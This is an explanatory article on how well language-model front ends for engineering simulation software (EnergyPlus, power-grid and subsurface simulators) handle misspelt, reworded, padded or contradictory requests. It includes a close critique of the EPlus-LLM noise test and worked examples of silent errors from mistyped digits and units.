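# Robustness of language-model interfaces for engineering tools to misspellings, tone and redundant or contradictory prompts

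## How a written request becomes an engineering model

Engineering simulation software calculates how a building, a machine or a power grid will behave. EnergyPlus, a widely used example developed by the US Department of Energy, computes a building's indoor temperatures and energy use from its geometry, materials, equipment and local climate. Such programs take code or a long input file in a fixed format, and preparing that input is slow, skilled work. *EPlus-LLM* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting up a simple building takes 35 to 56 minutes in EnergyPlus's own editor and 11 to 20 minutes in OpenStudio, a graphical program for the same purpose.

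In the 2020s researchers began to place a large language model between the user and the engineering software. A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce new text in response to a written request, called a prompt. The user describes the building in ordinary words, and the front end turns that description into a file the engineering software can run. With EPlus-LLM, a front end for EnergyPlus, Jiang and colleagues produced a file in about a minute, with about 30 seconds to type the prompt and another 30 to generate the file. That time does not include checking the file against the request, which matters because people misspell words, ramble, leave things out and contradict themselves.

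### From the sentence to the result

A user might type, "Simulate a building 30 m long, 40 m wide and 3.5 m high." The software first splits the sentence into tokens, short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a number. EPlus-LLM's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens. A common word such as "building" is usually a single token, while "bilding" typically breaks into several. The model therefore receives a different sequence of numbers for the misspelling, and it can connect the two spellings only through its training.

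The front end has to turn the tokens into a specification, a structured list of the values and choices in the user's request. Here the list is a length of 30 m, a width of 40 m and a height of 3.5 m. Some tools write this list out, while in others it exists only implicitly in the model's computation.

The next step is the input file, which EnergyPlus reads in a text format called IDF. The file describes walls, floor and roof as lists of corner coordinates. If each surface of a plain box lists its own corners, the height 3.5 appears twelve times, at the two upper corners of each of the four walls and at the four corners of the roof. The file also needs much that the user's sentence leaves out, such as windows. For prompts of this form, EPlus-LLM fixes the window-to-wall ratio, the share of the wall area that is glass, at 0.3, so the building's 490 m² of outside wall includes 147 m² of windows.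 The solver, the numerical core of the software, then solves the heat-balance equations and returns indoor temperatures and the energy for heating, cooling and electrical equipment.

### What the language model writes

Front ends differ mainly in how much of this chain they leave to the language model.

EPlus-LLM leaves nearly all the work to a fine-tuned language model, which writes the input file directly. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of one task, here pairs of building descriptions and finished IDF files. No other step comes between the prompt and the coordinates, so a misread word puts errors directly into the file, possibly on many lines. If the model turns 3.5 into 35 in some of the twelve places, the surfaces no longer meet and EnergyPlus stops. If it does so in all twelve, the file describes a valid building that is ten times too tall. Nothing obvious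 would make EnergyPlus reject that file, since Jiang and colleagues also simulated a building 90.5 m high without trouble.

Other tools have a general-purpose model write code or call existing software functions. *PFAgent* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a front end for power grids. The front end classifies the request, looks up relevant pages in the manual of ANDES, an open-source grid simulator, and has the model write a Python script. It then checks the script's syntax and device names, runs the script and reports the numbers. The workflow in *Automatic building energy model development and debugging* splits the job among several language-model agents. They tidy the building description, extract the information for the objects in the IDF file and generate those objects one at a time.

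A misread word can cause errors at more points when the language model writes code. PFAgent's classifier searches for marker phrases such as "explain" or "why", so a misspelling could in principle misroute a request before the language model writes anything. The script it then writes may call the right function with the wrong value, or load the wrong grid. She and colleagues list confusion between a built-in test case and the user's uploaded file among the most common causes of failure in such code. *Research and Prototyping Study of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Electromagnetic Simulations* (2025) describes a similar problem with geometry, where valid code draws a shape the user did not intend.

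Another risk is that automatic repair removes part of what the user requested. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) reports an example from development work with GEOS, a simulator for fluid flow and rock deformation underground. Regenerating a whole input file cleared some warnings but also removed the event that drove the solver, and with it the requested calculation.

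The most restrictive design has the model write only the specification. The model returns length 30, width 40, height 3.5, and a template that a human programmer wrote produces all twelve coordinates and the rest of the file. A misread word then puts a wrong value in one named slot, where a person can see it. A validator, which is non-AI code that checks a specification against fixed rules before anything runs, can also catch some of these errors. The design is narrow, because it cannot handle a request for a curved wall if the template has no slot for one.

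A wrong value that fits its slot is also accepted just as a correct one would be. *A Building as a Repository* (2026) reports a test of a compiler for structured building descriptions on 42 small programs, most of them deliberately faulty. The compiler rejected 29 programs, accepted ten as intended and let three faults through without reporting them. Two of those three faults were lengths in the wrong unit.

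Working tools mix these designs. In Taverniers and colleagues' system, the language model extracts the geometry, controls and simulation time, fixed code builds every part of the input it has rules for, and the language model writes the rest. For some requests, PFAgent fills in a template script without using the language model.

### Loud errors and silent errors

In conversation, a reader can accept a chatbot's reply that a building is "about 4 m high". An engineering assistant, She and colleagues argue, has to follow the simulator's exact commands in the right order, carry earlier changes forward from one request to the next, and return numbers that someone can check against the code. The request also has to supply numbers, because a vague description can't be entered into an equation. IBPSA-USA's advice column on building simulation, *What contextual elements are most critical*, contrasts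 "efficient chiller" with "COP = 5.8", where COP is the cooling a machine delivers per unit of electricity.

Some mistakes stop the solver. According to Jiang and colleagues, a missing decimal point, or a wall edge 0.01 m away from its neighbour, is enough to make EnergyPlus report severe errors and quit. This is a nuisance, but a safe one, since no result comes out for anyone to believe. Other mistakes leave a silent error: a wrong model that runs without an error message and returns plausible numbers. Zhang, Chen and Ford (2024), in *Advancing Building Energy Modeling with Large Language Models*, give the example of an incorrect occupancy schedule, the table of hours at which people are in the building. EnergyPlus will happily simulate an office that fills up at midnight. The energy figures come out wrong, though perhaps not wrong enough to look strange. (Zhang and colleagues offer this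 as an illustration, not as a test result.)

Misread requests probably go undetected more often than typing errors in the input file. A solver can only test whether its input is consistent and computable, not whether it matches what the user wrote. A stray character tends to make the file inconsistent, while a misunderstanding tends to produce a consistent model of the wrong thing.

Taverniers and colleagues requested injection of carbon dioxide at 2 kg/s for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring without injection until day 3,650. The generated input files instead used 10 or 5 kg/s and did not stop the injection. The system then checked whether the increase in stored gas equalled the mass injected. The check passed because the simulation conserved mass, even though the injection rate was wrong. Even at 5 kg/s, injecting until day 3,650 would amount to more than six times the mass requested.

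In a separate test, Taverniers and colleagues planted seven defects in an underground flow model and switched off the checks that normally precede a run. Five defects crashed the solver or failed the physics checks afterwards. A negative rock density went undetected, as did a sealing layer with the same permeability as the storage zone it was supposed to seal. Seven hand-picked defects cannot show how often such errors go undetected, but the permeability case shows that a value can be reasonable for rock in general and still be wrong for a particular layer.

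The available success rates come from mechanical engineering. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,000 cleanly worded descriptions of pendulums, vehicles and similar systems of rigid bodies. They compared each resulting simulation model with a reference model that an expert had prepared. Claude Opus 4.8 produced a simulation that ran in 99.7% of cases and passed every comparison in 91.4%. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 98.9% and 86.0%.

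The comparisons behind that gap also cover the engineering model's internal structure and parameters, and some differences there may leave the motion unchanged, so not all of the gap consists of wrong answers. On the computed motion alone, Claude Opus 4.8 matched the reference in 96.1% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 91.5%. So between 4 and 8 of every 100 requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and between 7 and 13 of every 100 to GPT-5.2, produced an engineering model that ran but did not fully match the reference. These requests contained no misspellings or omissions, so any errors caused by imperfect input would add to this baseline.

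The size of the difference between the requested value and the one used is a poor guide to the damage. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) distinguishes silent errors from loud ones, which visibly break the run, and benign ones, which barely affect the result. In its example, a user requests a time step of 2 femtoseconds for a simulation of atoms. Using 1 femtosecond is benign, but using 3, which is equally far from the request, is a silent error that corrupts the thermodynamics without crashing the run.

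Noticing such errors takes expertise, and natural-language front ends appeal most to people who lack it. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) uses the term "false summit" for a simulation that looks correct to its operator because the operator doesn't know enough to see the errors. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of 66 studies, calls "executable but wrong" the critical risk in building energy modelling, but finds that evaluations in that area mostly measure productivity, tagging accuracy and whether the models run. It is therefore hard to tell from the research literature how common false summits are in building simulation.

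### Kinds of imperfect input

Testers check a front end's tolerance by deliberately changing a good prompt, and each change is called a perturbation. A meaning-preserving perturbation does not change the correct engineering model, while a meaning-changing one makes a different model correct or leaves no single correct model. Some familiar kinds of bad input do not fit neatly into either category, as variations on the 30 by 40 by 3.5 m building show.

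| Imperfection | Example | Effect on meaning | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt word | "a bilding 30 m lnog" | Preserved | The same model |
| Mistyped number | "35 m high" | Changed | A 35 m building, or a question |
| Change of tone or wording | "Hey, can you model me a building?", then the same dimensions | Preserved | The same model |
| Redundant text | "The architect's last project was 12 m high." | Preserved | The same model |
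| Missing filler words | "building 30 m long, 40 m wide, 3.5 m high" | Preserved | The same model |
| Missing value | No height | Changed | A question, or a default that the user can see |
| Contradiction | "3.5 m high, with outer walls 5 m high" | Changed | A question or a refusal |

The sentence about the architect is a distractor, which is irrelevant text that looks as if it might matter to the task. Whether a remark is a distractor depends on the engineering, not the grammar. For example, "The house next door is 12 m high" is irrelevant to a request for a floor area, but it matters in a request for energy use because that house casts a shadow.

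Omission is the least clear-cut category because what counts as a missing value depends on the tool. The original sentence specified no windows, materials or location, but it would not be considered defective if the front end had sensible defaults. Taverniers and colleagues' system applies a predefined default and records it, or stops and asks the user if it recognises an ambiguity for which it has no rule. They concede that the system can still miss an unspecified choice if neither the language model nor a rule detects it.

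Robustness is the degree to which the output stays correct when the input is perturbed. Write $F(x)$ for the model that the front end builds from prompt $x$, $G(x)$ for the correct one, and $p(x)$ for the prompt after perturbation. The front end handles the perturbation correctly if

$$F(p(x)) = G(p(x)).$$

Let $G(x)$ be the correct engineering model for a request $x$, and let $p(x)$ be the request after a perturbation. If the perturbation preserves the meaning, then $G(p(x)) = G(x)$ and the output should not change. If it alters the meaning, the output should change to match. If $G(p(x))$ does not exist, the only correct output is a question or a refusal.

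Testing only whether $F(p(x)) = F(x)$, that is, whether the output stays the same, is not enough, because a front end that built the same house for every prompt would always pass. A model that pulls every unusual prompt towards the nearest one in its training data has a milder form of the same fault. Its output would not change with the misspelling "bilding", but it might also fail to change when the user specifies a different height.

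## The EPlus-LLM noise test and what its perfect score covers

In the abstract of their 2024 paper on EPlus-LLM, the front end that writes EnergyPlus files directly, Jiang and colleagues report 100% accuracy and robustness to interference "including but not limited to" different tones, misspellings, omissions and redundancies. The evidence on noise consists of 32 prompts. A review, *Exploring Gen-AI applications in building research and industry* (2024), repeats the robustness claim without qualification, and Jiang's website lists the EPlus-LLM paper as a top 1% highly cited paper.

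### Training on four sentence templates

The language model in EPlus-LLM is Flan-T5, a version of Google's T5 further trained to follow written instructions. Its encoder reads the whole prompt, and its decoder then writes the output token by token. According to the public model card, EPlus-LLM uses the Flan-T5-large size.

Without fine-tuning, Flan-T5 did not produce a usable file. When Jiang and colleagues requested a file for a 20 by 40 by 4 m building, it returned "It will use a total of 0.002 kilowatts." With one worked example in the prompt, it produced a few garbled words from the start of a file and stopped.

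Jiang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 70,000 pairs of building descriptions and finished IDF files. They chose the dimensions, window areas and internal loads by Latin hypercube sampling, a method that spreads the samples evenly over the range of every parameter, and generated an IDF file for each combination. A Python script then turned the same parameters into English with four sentence templates:

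- The size template gives the length, width and height.
- The ratio template adds the window-to-wall ratio.
- The window template also adds the sill height, the window height and the jamb width, which is the gap between the side of the window and the edge of the wall.
- The full template adds the floor area per occupant and the power of lighting and equipment per square metre.

The templates contain 3, 4, 7 and 10 numbers respectively. Training took about 16 hours on one graphics processor. It ran for 32,000 steps of five pairs each, so the model processed each description two or three times on average.

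Jiang and colleagues don't mention any misspelt or reworded descriptions in the training data. If there were none, the noise test was fair because the system had not been trained for it, and any tolerance of noise must come mainly from Flan-T5's earlier training on ordinary text.

### The 152 tests

The standard test had 80 prompts. For each template, Jiang and colleagues generated ten prompts at random and wrote ten by hand, mostly with round numbers. They compared the generated IDF file and building model with a reference, as well as the simulated indoor temperature and the energy for heating, cooling and electricity. All 80 matched. This check is much stricter than testing whether EnergyPlus runs the file.

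The EPlus-LLM noise test used four kinds of noise: changes of tone, spelling mistakes, omitted words and extra words. Each kind was tested twice on each of the four templates, for a total of 32 tests. The reported accuracy was again 100%.

The remaining 40 tests used four sentence formats that were absent from the training data, with ten prompts for each format. Three of the formats combine familiar pieces in new ways, such as giving the building's size and then going directly to its lighting and equipment. The fourth is the full template without the window-to-wall ratio and the jamb width. Jiang and colleagues call the system's success on these prompts "a certain degree of self-learning", although all four formats reuse phrases from the training templates almost word for word.

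A perfect score matters more here than in most tests. In the October 2025 talk *Toward Automated Building Energy Modeling with Large Language Models*, Jiang equates 99% accuracy with 0%, because at 99% the process still needs a person. The test is small for such a demanding standard. It has two prompts per combination, and 32 successes in a row would be unsurprising even if a few per cent of all noisy prompts failed.

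### What the noise left alone

The paper prints 16 of the 32 noisy prompts, one for each combination of noise and template, next to the clean prompts behind them.

The spelling mistakes look like hasty typing. "Simulatte a bilding that is 30.00 meteres long" is typical, and the full template also has "lightnng" and "consuption". The hardest is probably "hi" for "high", because "hi" is itself a word. None of the mistakes changes a digit or turns one unit into another.

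A reader hardly needs the omitted words. The size template becomes "building 30.00 meters long, 40.00 meters wide, 3.50 meters high", and elsewhere "ratio" or "rate" is dropped. The printed examples of omission keep every value, so they don't test what happens when one is missing.

The "tone" variations are paraphrases that barely change the tone. None of the four printed examples is chatty, rude, hesitant or polite. A typical one begins "Create a model representing a building with dimensions of 30.00 meters in length", which is neutral and slightly stiffer than the original. The version of the full template makes one useful change, writing out "square meters per person" where the training sentence has "m2/people".

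The extra words are mostly absurd. One prompt begins "Simulate a giraffe building that is 30.00 marshmallow meters long", and another breaks up a technical term into "bubblegum window-to-pickle wall ratio". Such words differ sharply from the training sentences, but they don't conflict with the building details because they match no field in an IDF file. The noisy version of the full template is closer to what a person might write and reads like a property brochure, with a "soaring window height" that "reaches an impressive 12.80 meters". None of the extra text contains a second number, so the system never has to choose between two heights.

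The 16 printed prompts contain 96 parameter values, all identical to those in the clean prompts, down to the two decimal places, and in the same order. A short script could fill in the right specification each time by reading the decimal numbers in sequence and ignoring the words. It could tell the templates apart by counting the numbers, because the templates contain 3, 4, 7 and 10 of them.

The tests with unseen formats suggest that EPlus-LLM does more than read numbers by position. One of those formats gives the size, the window-to-wall ratio and then the three internal loads. It has seven numbers, as many as the window template, but the last three mean something else. The example on EPlus-LLM's model card uses this format to describe a building 3.5 m high, with 8 m² per person, 6 W/m² of lighting and 8.8 W/m² of equipment. A script that relied on position alone would read the 8 as the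 height of the window sill in metres, which is higher than the wall. To get such prompts right, the system has to use the words, or at least the typical size of each number. But Jiang and colleagues did not add noise to these formats, so the tests don't show whether it can still use the words when they are misspelt.

The order of the values is another gap. In their introduction, Jiang and colleagues tell users that they can enter "height: xxx; width: xxx; length: xxx" without worrying about the expected format. This reverses the order of the values in the training sentences, but none of the prompts they print and none of the four unseen formats does so.

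### A window that contradicts itself

The window template and the full template describe the same window twice. The sill height, window height and jamb width determine the window-to-wall ratio, which the prompt also states. In the printed noise prompts, the two descriptions disagree, so no single building model is correct.

Jiang and colleagues do not mention this. The calculation that follows is not theirs, but independent arithmetic on the numbers in their prompts.

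With a jamb of 0.01 m, the window covers practically the full width of the wall. (The text of the paper gives 0.1 m instead, but on walls this long the difference changes the ratio by less than 1%.) Suppose that "window height" means the height of the window's top edge above the floor. The width then cancels, which leaves

$$\text{window-to-wall ratio} \approx \frac{\text{top edge} - \text{sill height}}{\text{wall height}}.$$

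One of the handwritten prompts has a 10 m wall, a sill height of 3 m and a window height of 7 m. The formula gives (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.40, exactly the ratio in the prompt. If "window height" means the vertical size of the glass, the ratio is simply 7 / 10 = 0.70. The same two calculations are possible for every printed test prompt that gives a window position:

| Test and template | Wall height (m) | Sill height (m) | "Window height" (m) | Stated ratio | Ratio if top edge | Ratio if vertical size |
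|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, window, random | 42.10 | 12.63 | 29.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Standard, window, handwritten | 10.00 | 3.00 | 7.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Standard, full, random | 35.30 | 12.35 | 22.94 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Standard, full, handwritten | 20.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Noise, window | 55.50 | 8.72 | 49.39 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Noise, full | 16.00 | 3.20 | 12.80 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

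The top-edge reading fits all four standard prompts. It also fits the example prompt on the model card of EPlus-LLM's successor, *EPlus LLMv2* (2025), where (65.82 − 33.91) / 99.73 matches the stated ratio of 0.32. The term therefore very probably has this meaning in the training data. On this reading, the noise prompts give a ratio of 0.44 for a window that covers 73% of the wall and 0.35 for one that covers 60%.

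The paper's text, however, defines window height as the vertical dimension of the window. Under that definition, all six prompts conflict with their stated ratios. The building in the noise test is also impossible, because the top of the window would be at 8.72 + 49.39 = 58.11 m on a wall 55.5 m high. The noise prompts are therefore inconsistent under either reading.

The mismatch looks like an editing slip. In the standard prompts, the window is always at mid-height in the wall. A window from 8.72 to 49.39 m would be at mid-height in a wall 58.1 m high, with a ratio of 0.70, and the window in the other noise prompt would fit a ratio of 0.60. Perhaps someone took the window values from one building and typed a different wall height or ratio. Users who adapt an old prompt could make the same mistake.

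The clean prompts already contain the conflict, so all eight printed noisy versions of these two templates contain it too. These eight make up a quarter of the noise test. The share rises to half if the unprinted prompts for the same templates also contain the conflict.

### What accuracy means for such a prompt

The two window descriptions produce quite different buildings. The full-template noise prompt specifies a building of 83.5 by 55 by 16 m, with 4,432 m² of outside wall. If all four sides have windows, a ratio of 0.35 gives about 1,550 m² of glass, while a window from 3.20 to 12.80 m gives about 2,660 m². A reference model can contain only one of these glass areas, and its energy use would depend on which one.

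Jiang and colleagues may have built the reference from one of the conflicting values, and the system may have matched it. The 100% score would then be correct only relative to a choice that the prompt does not determine. They may instead have compared each noisy prompt's output with the clean prompt's output, in which case the score shows only that misspellings and mentions of giraffes did not change the answer. They could also have counted every file that ran as correct, but that seems unlikely, since they report a match with the ground truth for all 152 tests.

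The paper does not specify which value the reference used or which one the output followed, and it shows no generated building for these prompts. The system can place a window from the ratio alone, as in the ratio template, or from the sill height and window height alone, as in the shortened unseen format. The ratio and the heights may always have agreed in training, in which case the training data would not determine which to use when they differ.

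A question or a refusal would have been the right response, but every training example ended in a finished IDF file, so the system has learned only to produce such files. The trained EPlus-LLM model is public, so anyone could run the two prompts and read the window's coordinates from the resulting files.

The rest of the result still counts despite the slip, because the size and ratio templates contain no such conflict, and Flan-T5 apparently coped with "bilding" and "hi" there without training on such noise. Jiang and colleagues also deserve credit for testing noise at all, for comparing simulation results as well as files, and for printing enough of their prompts that others can check them. They acknowledge that the platform handles only relatively simple cases, such as rectangular buildings, and cannot follow an instruction to put a window at a particular position in the south wall.

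### Whether later studies repeated the test

The group's later work has expanded the range of buildings much more than it has expanded the published evidence on noise. Jiang and Chen's (2026) slides for an engineering conference, *Transforming Building Energy Modeling Processes with Large Language Models*, summarise two follow-up papers from 2025.

One of them tested prompting without fine-tuning on 18 open models with 6 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The three tasks were a plain box with one window, a typical building with occupants and equipment, and a real building at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The prompts contained worked examples, explanations of the task or a division into smaller steps. A single example was enough for the typical building, but Jiang and Chen conclude that prompting is not enough for complex buildings. They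 mention no noisy prompts in their summary.

A separate group, using smaller models, reached a similar conclusion about prompting. *A Comparative Analysis of Fine-Tuning and Prompt Engineering for LLM-Based Automation* (2026) tested GPT-2 Medium, OPT-350M and Flan-T5 Base on buildings with rooftop solar panels, where the EnergyPlus file must also have the correct panel tilt and spacing. Prompts with zero, one or two examples failed to produce simulations that ran. Fine-tuning the same models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, produced working building and panel designs.

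The study's abstract calls fine-tuning a "robust strategy", but it reports no test with misspelt, padded or reworded prompts, so "robust" seems to mean that the method works reliably on clean input. The three models are tiny and old by 2026 standards, so their failure is weak evidence of how well a current general-purpose model would do with the same prompts.

The other 2025 follow-up produced EPlus-LLMv2, which uses the larger Flan-T5-xxl and 490,000 training models. It handles L-, T- and U-shaped buildings, pitched roofs, several thermal zones and daily schedules. Jiang and Chen report 100% accuracy in 402 validation cases. Their slide on robustness lists unseen descriptions, omissions, spelling mistakes and different styles of description, which covers most of the 2024 categories but not extra words. The slide gives neither the number of noisy prompts nor a separate score for them. It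 also refers to the preparation of the training data, so it is unclear whether the system had already seen these variations in training.

The richer descriptions give users more chances to contradict themselves. The example prompt on the EPlus-LLMv2 model card gives the wall insulation as both a thermal resistance of 1.6 m²K/W and a U-factor of 0.63 W/m²K. These are reciprocals, so a user who edits one but not the other creates the same kind of conflict as the window values in the 2024 test. The card also lists a May 2025 bug fix made after a user's feedback, but doesn't describe the bug.

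Jiang's *LLM-BEM-Engineer*, a still later system, includes noise as a separate test category. A general-purpose model, DeepSeek-Chat, first sorts the user's sentences into geometry, construction and use, air conditioning, and water systems. Fine-tuned versions of Flan-T5-xl then build each part. DeepSeek-Chat is instructed to extract only the relevant sentences, which could keep irrelevant text from the fine-tuned models but could also discard a sentence that matters.

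The accompanying benchmark has one set of detailed prompts and another of noisy and high-level ones. Jiang defines robustness as correctly inferring what the user wants from "noisy, ambiguous, or incomplete inputs". This definition covers much more than the 2024 test, whose printed prompts never left out a value on purpose. It also counts a correct guess as a success, even where an engineer might prefer a clarifying question. The project's page gives no scores for either set.

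## Misspellings, mistyped numbers and wrong units

The misspellings that Jiang and colleagues printed from the EPlus-LLM noise test changed letters but no digits or units. People who type quickly also hit wrong digits, leave the k out of kN and misspell the names of parts. Five kinds of error should be treated separately because they take different information to repair: a string that is not a word ("hieght"), a real word in the wrong place ("with" for "width"), a mistyped number, a wrong unit, and a misspelled name that has to match an object in an existing model. Only the first kind can usually be repaired with knowledge of the language alone, and even that repair sometimes fails.

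### How a model gets from "hieght" to "height"

The tokeniser, the software that splits a prompt into tokens, usually keeps "height" whole but breaks misspellings such as "hieght" and "bilding" into shorter pieces. The pieces of "hieght" might be "h", "ieg" and "ht", though the split varies from model to model. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give the example of "young", a single token, and "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg".

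The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that it learned in training. The vector for "height" reflects many sentences about walls, people and mountains. The vectors for "ieg" and "ht" reflect whatever words those pieces occurred in, so nothing yet connects them to a vertical dimension. The model can't compare letters as a spell-checker does, because it receives each token as one unit. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, a 2025 paper, reports that language models can spell out a word but have trouble recognising single characters inside it. They begin to use knowledge of characters reliably only in their intermediate layers.

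The model repairs the misspelling as the vectors pass through those layers, where a mechanism called attention mixes information between tokens. Tsuji and colleagues studied this with a dictionary task in which a model had to answer "cygnet" when given the definition "a young swan". They inserted random letters or digits into the important words of the definition and looked for neurons that responded to the typos but not to clean text, even when it was split into as many tokens. Neurons in the early and late layers seem to use neighbouring pieces, and those in the middle layers the wider sentence. In "30 m long, 40 m wide, hieght 3.5 m", the fragments of "hieght" suggest "height", and so does the rest of the sentence, which already gives the length and width.

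Larger models handle typos better. With one typo in the most important word of each question, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 (2024) answered 86% of questions correctly, and the 27-billion-parameter version answered 95%. Tsuji and colleagues used only questions that both versions had answered correctly without typos.

Odd token boundaries are only part of the difficulty with misspellings. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, split the same text into different tokens, so that "probable" became "prob" and "able". In OLMo-2 7B, an open model, the internal differences between the two versions shrank during training in most layers but grew in the last one. The model had partly learned to treat the two splits as equivalent, although it was trained only on the standard one.

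In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) made every character a separate token. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, Qwen3-32B (2025) still scored 93.0%, down from 95.6% with normal tokens. Llama 3.1 8B (2024) fell from 82.8% to 69.6%, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

A misspelling changes the letters as well as the boundaries, which can do more harm than changing the boundaries alone. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one character in 10% of the words in GSM8K problems. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 69.8% to 51.8% when they replaced the character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard, and to 42.0% when they swapped two adjacent characters. Both drops are larger than the one Zhuo and colleagues measured for the same model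 when they split every word into pieces, but the two set-ups differed, since the model's scores on unaltered problems were not the same.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless blame fragmentation, arguing that unusual fragments draw the model's attention away from the useful parts of the prompt. Across 4,160 examples, fragmentation was the best single predictor of a right answer turning wrong. Their direct comparison is less convincing, because swapped letters broke up words as much as keyboard errors did but did not lower the score below that of harmless padding. With prompts of equal length, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.2% with padding, 64.2% with keyboard errors and 68.2% with swapped letters. The size of the effect also varied between experiments. At the same nominal error rate, keyboard errors lowered this model's score by 18 points in the main test, 5 in this comparison and 38 in an experiment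 on 100 problems.

In Llama 3.1 8B, corrupted words drew more attention in BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about a passage, than in GSM8K's maths word problems, but BoolQ scores fell much less. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to whether the rest of the prompt can replace the damaged evidence. Like a word problem, an engineering request usually gives each dimension once, so the rest of the prompt may not replace a damaged one. Recovery also fails when two corrections fit equally well. In "put a wll 3 m from the pump", "wll" could mean a wall or a well.

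### Real words in the wrong place

"With" typed for "width" is harder to detect in principle, because the tokeniser returns an ordinary token and a spell-checker accepts the word. In "length 30 m, with 40 m, height 3.5 m", the pattern of the list still reveals the mistake. There is no such pattern in "The roof is now insulated" when the user meant "not". The sentence is grammatical and plausible, so it contains nothing that a front end could use to detect the error.

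The nearest measurement comes from speech recognition, which often substitutes words that sound alike. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about written passages and about machine transcripts of the same passages read aloud. Its answers matched the reference exactly in 59.97% of cases with the written text and 49.45% with the transcripts. The transcripts also contain misspellings and split words, so substituted words account for only part of the loss. Additional training raised the scores to 67.88% on written text and 58.33% on transcripts, which narrowed the gap only from 10.52 to 9.55 percentage points.

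### A mistyped digit in a beam

A mistyped number is usually harder to detect than a misspelled word because the result is often another valid number, as when 0.2 becomes 0.02. Suresh and colleagues left numerals unchanged in their typing-error test because errors in them would be unrecoverable. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) exempted both digits and number words so that its scores would not reflect altered values. These exclusions are sensible in a test of spelling, but they leave out the mistakes that matter most in an engineering request.

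A cantilever, a beam fixed at one end and free at the other, shows what one digit can do. For a load $F$ at the free end, the tip moves by

$$\delta = \frac{4FL^3}{Ebh^3},$$

where $L$ is the beam's length, $E$ the stiffness of its material, $b$ the width of its cross-section and $h$ the depth. Take a steel beam with $F$ = 1 kN, $L$ = 2 m, $E$ = 210 GPa, $b$ = 0.1 m and $h$ = 0.2 m. The tip moves by

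$$\delta = \frac{4 \times 1000 \times 2^3}{210 \times 10^9 \times 0.1 \times 0.2^3} \approx 0.00019\ \text{m},$$

or about 0.19 mm. If the user types an extra zero and enters $h$ = 0.02 m, the depth is ten times smaller. Because the depth enters the formula cubed, the deflection is a thousand times larger, about 190 mm.

A linear solver, which assumes that deflection grows in proportion to load, returns this number without a warning. The input describes a realistic beam, since a steel bar 100 mm wide and 20 mm deep is an ordinary product. The bending stress at the fixed end rises from 3 to 300 MPa, which is above the 235 MPa at which one common grade of structural steel begins to deform permanently but below the 355 MPa limit of another. The solver doesn't compare the stress with these limits unless someone adds that check. The drawn deflection may also look normal, since many programs automatically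 scale it to fit the screen.

An engineer would probably question a tip deflection of 190 mm, but a smaller error is harder to spot. If the user hits the neighbouring key and enters $h$ = 0.3 m, the computed deflection drops to about 0.056 mm. This errs on the unsafe side, because the beam appears more than three times as stiff as it is, yet both the input and the result look reasonable.

### Wrong units

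Getting one or two letters of a unit wrong causes the same kind of error. If $E$ is entered as 210 MPa instead of 210 GPa, the calculated deflection of the original beam is again 190 mm. M and N are adjacent on an English keyboard, so a single typing error can turn "mm" into "nm" and change a length by a factor of a million.

Context helps somewhat more with wrong units than with mistyped digits. If the request includes the word "steel", a model could use steel's usual stiffness to detect that 210 MPa is a thousand times too low. Without that word, 210 MPa might be the stiffness of a soft plastic. Wrong length units are harder to detect, because "2 ft" and "2 m" are both plausible for a short beam, and the difference changes this deflection by a factor of about 35.

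An engineering test also cannot simply reuse a general test's method for generating typing errors, because some of those errors can change a unit. Suresh and colleagues count wrong capital letters as harmless typos, which is reasonable for a general knowledge question. But changing MPa to mPa makes a value smaller by nine orders of magnitude, and a test that treats the two as equivalent would reward a front end for ignoring that difference. Unit and range checks in ordinary code can catch some of these errors, but not a wrong value that is still possible.

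### What misspellings cost in measured accuracy

The large tests of misspelling use general questions instead of engineering requests and mostly cover small open models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers usually take questions with known answers, mistype a fixed share of the words and compare the models' scores on the original and mistyped versions.

Suresh and colleagues added typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, at rates from 5% to 75% of words. They changed only the questions, not the instructions, and repeated each test with five random sets of typos. Most of the loss in accuracy occurred at low typo rates. GPT-4o mini (2024) lost 7 points when 5% of the words had typos and only another 6 by the time 75% did. The drops were somewhat smaller on a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions that might have been in the models' training data, so some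 of the original loss may have come from disturbing the wording of memorised questions.

A second measurement on MMLU casts doubt on the size of that early drop. In *LANTERN* (2026), Kodavali and Singh tested 12 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, mistyping, doubling or deleting letters in 10%, 30% and 50% of the words. The largest drop on MMLU was 10.6%, for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct (2024). They also tested Llama 3.1 8B, for which Suresh and colleagues report a loss of almost 16 points with only 5% of words mistyped. The results evidently depend as much on the details of the set-up as on the number of typos.

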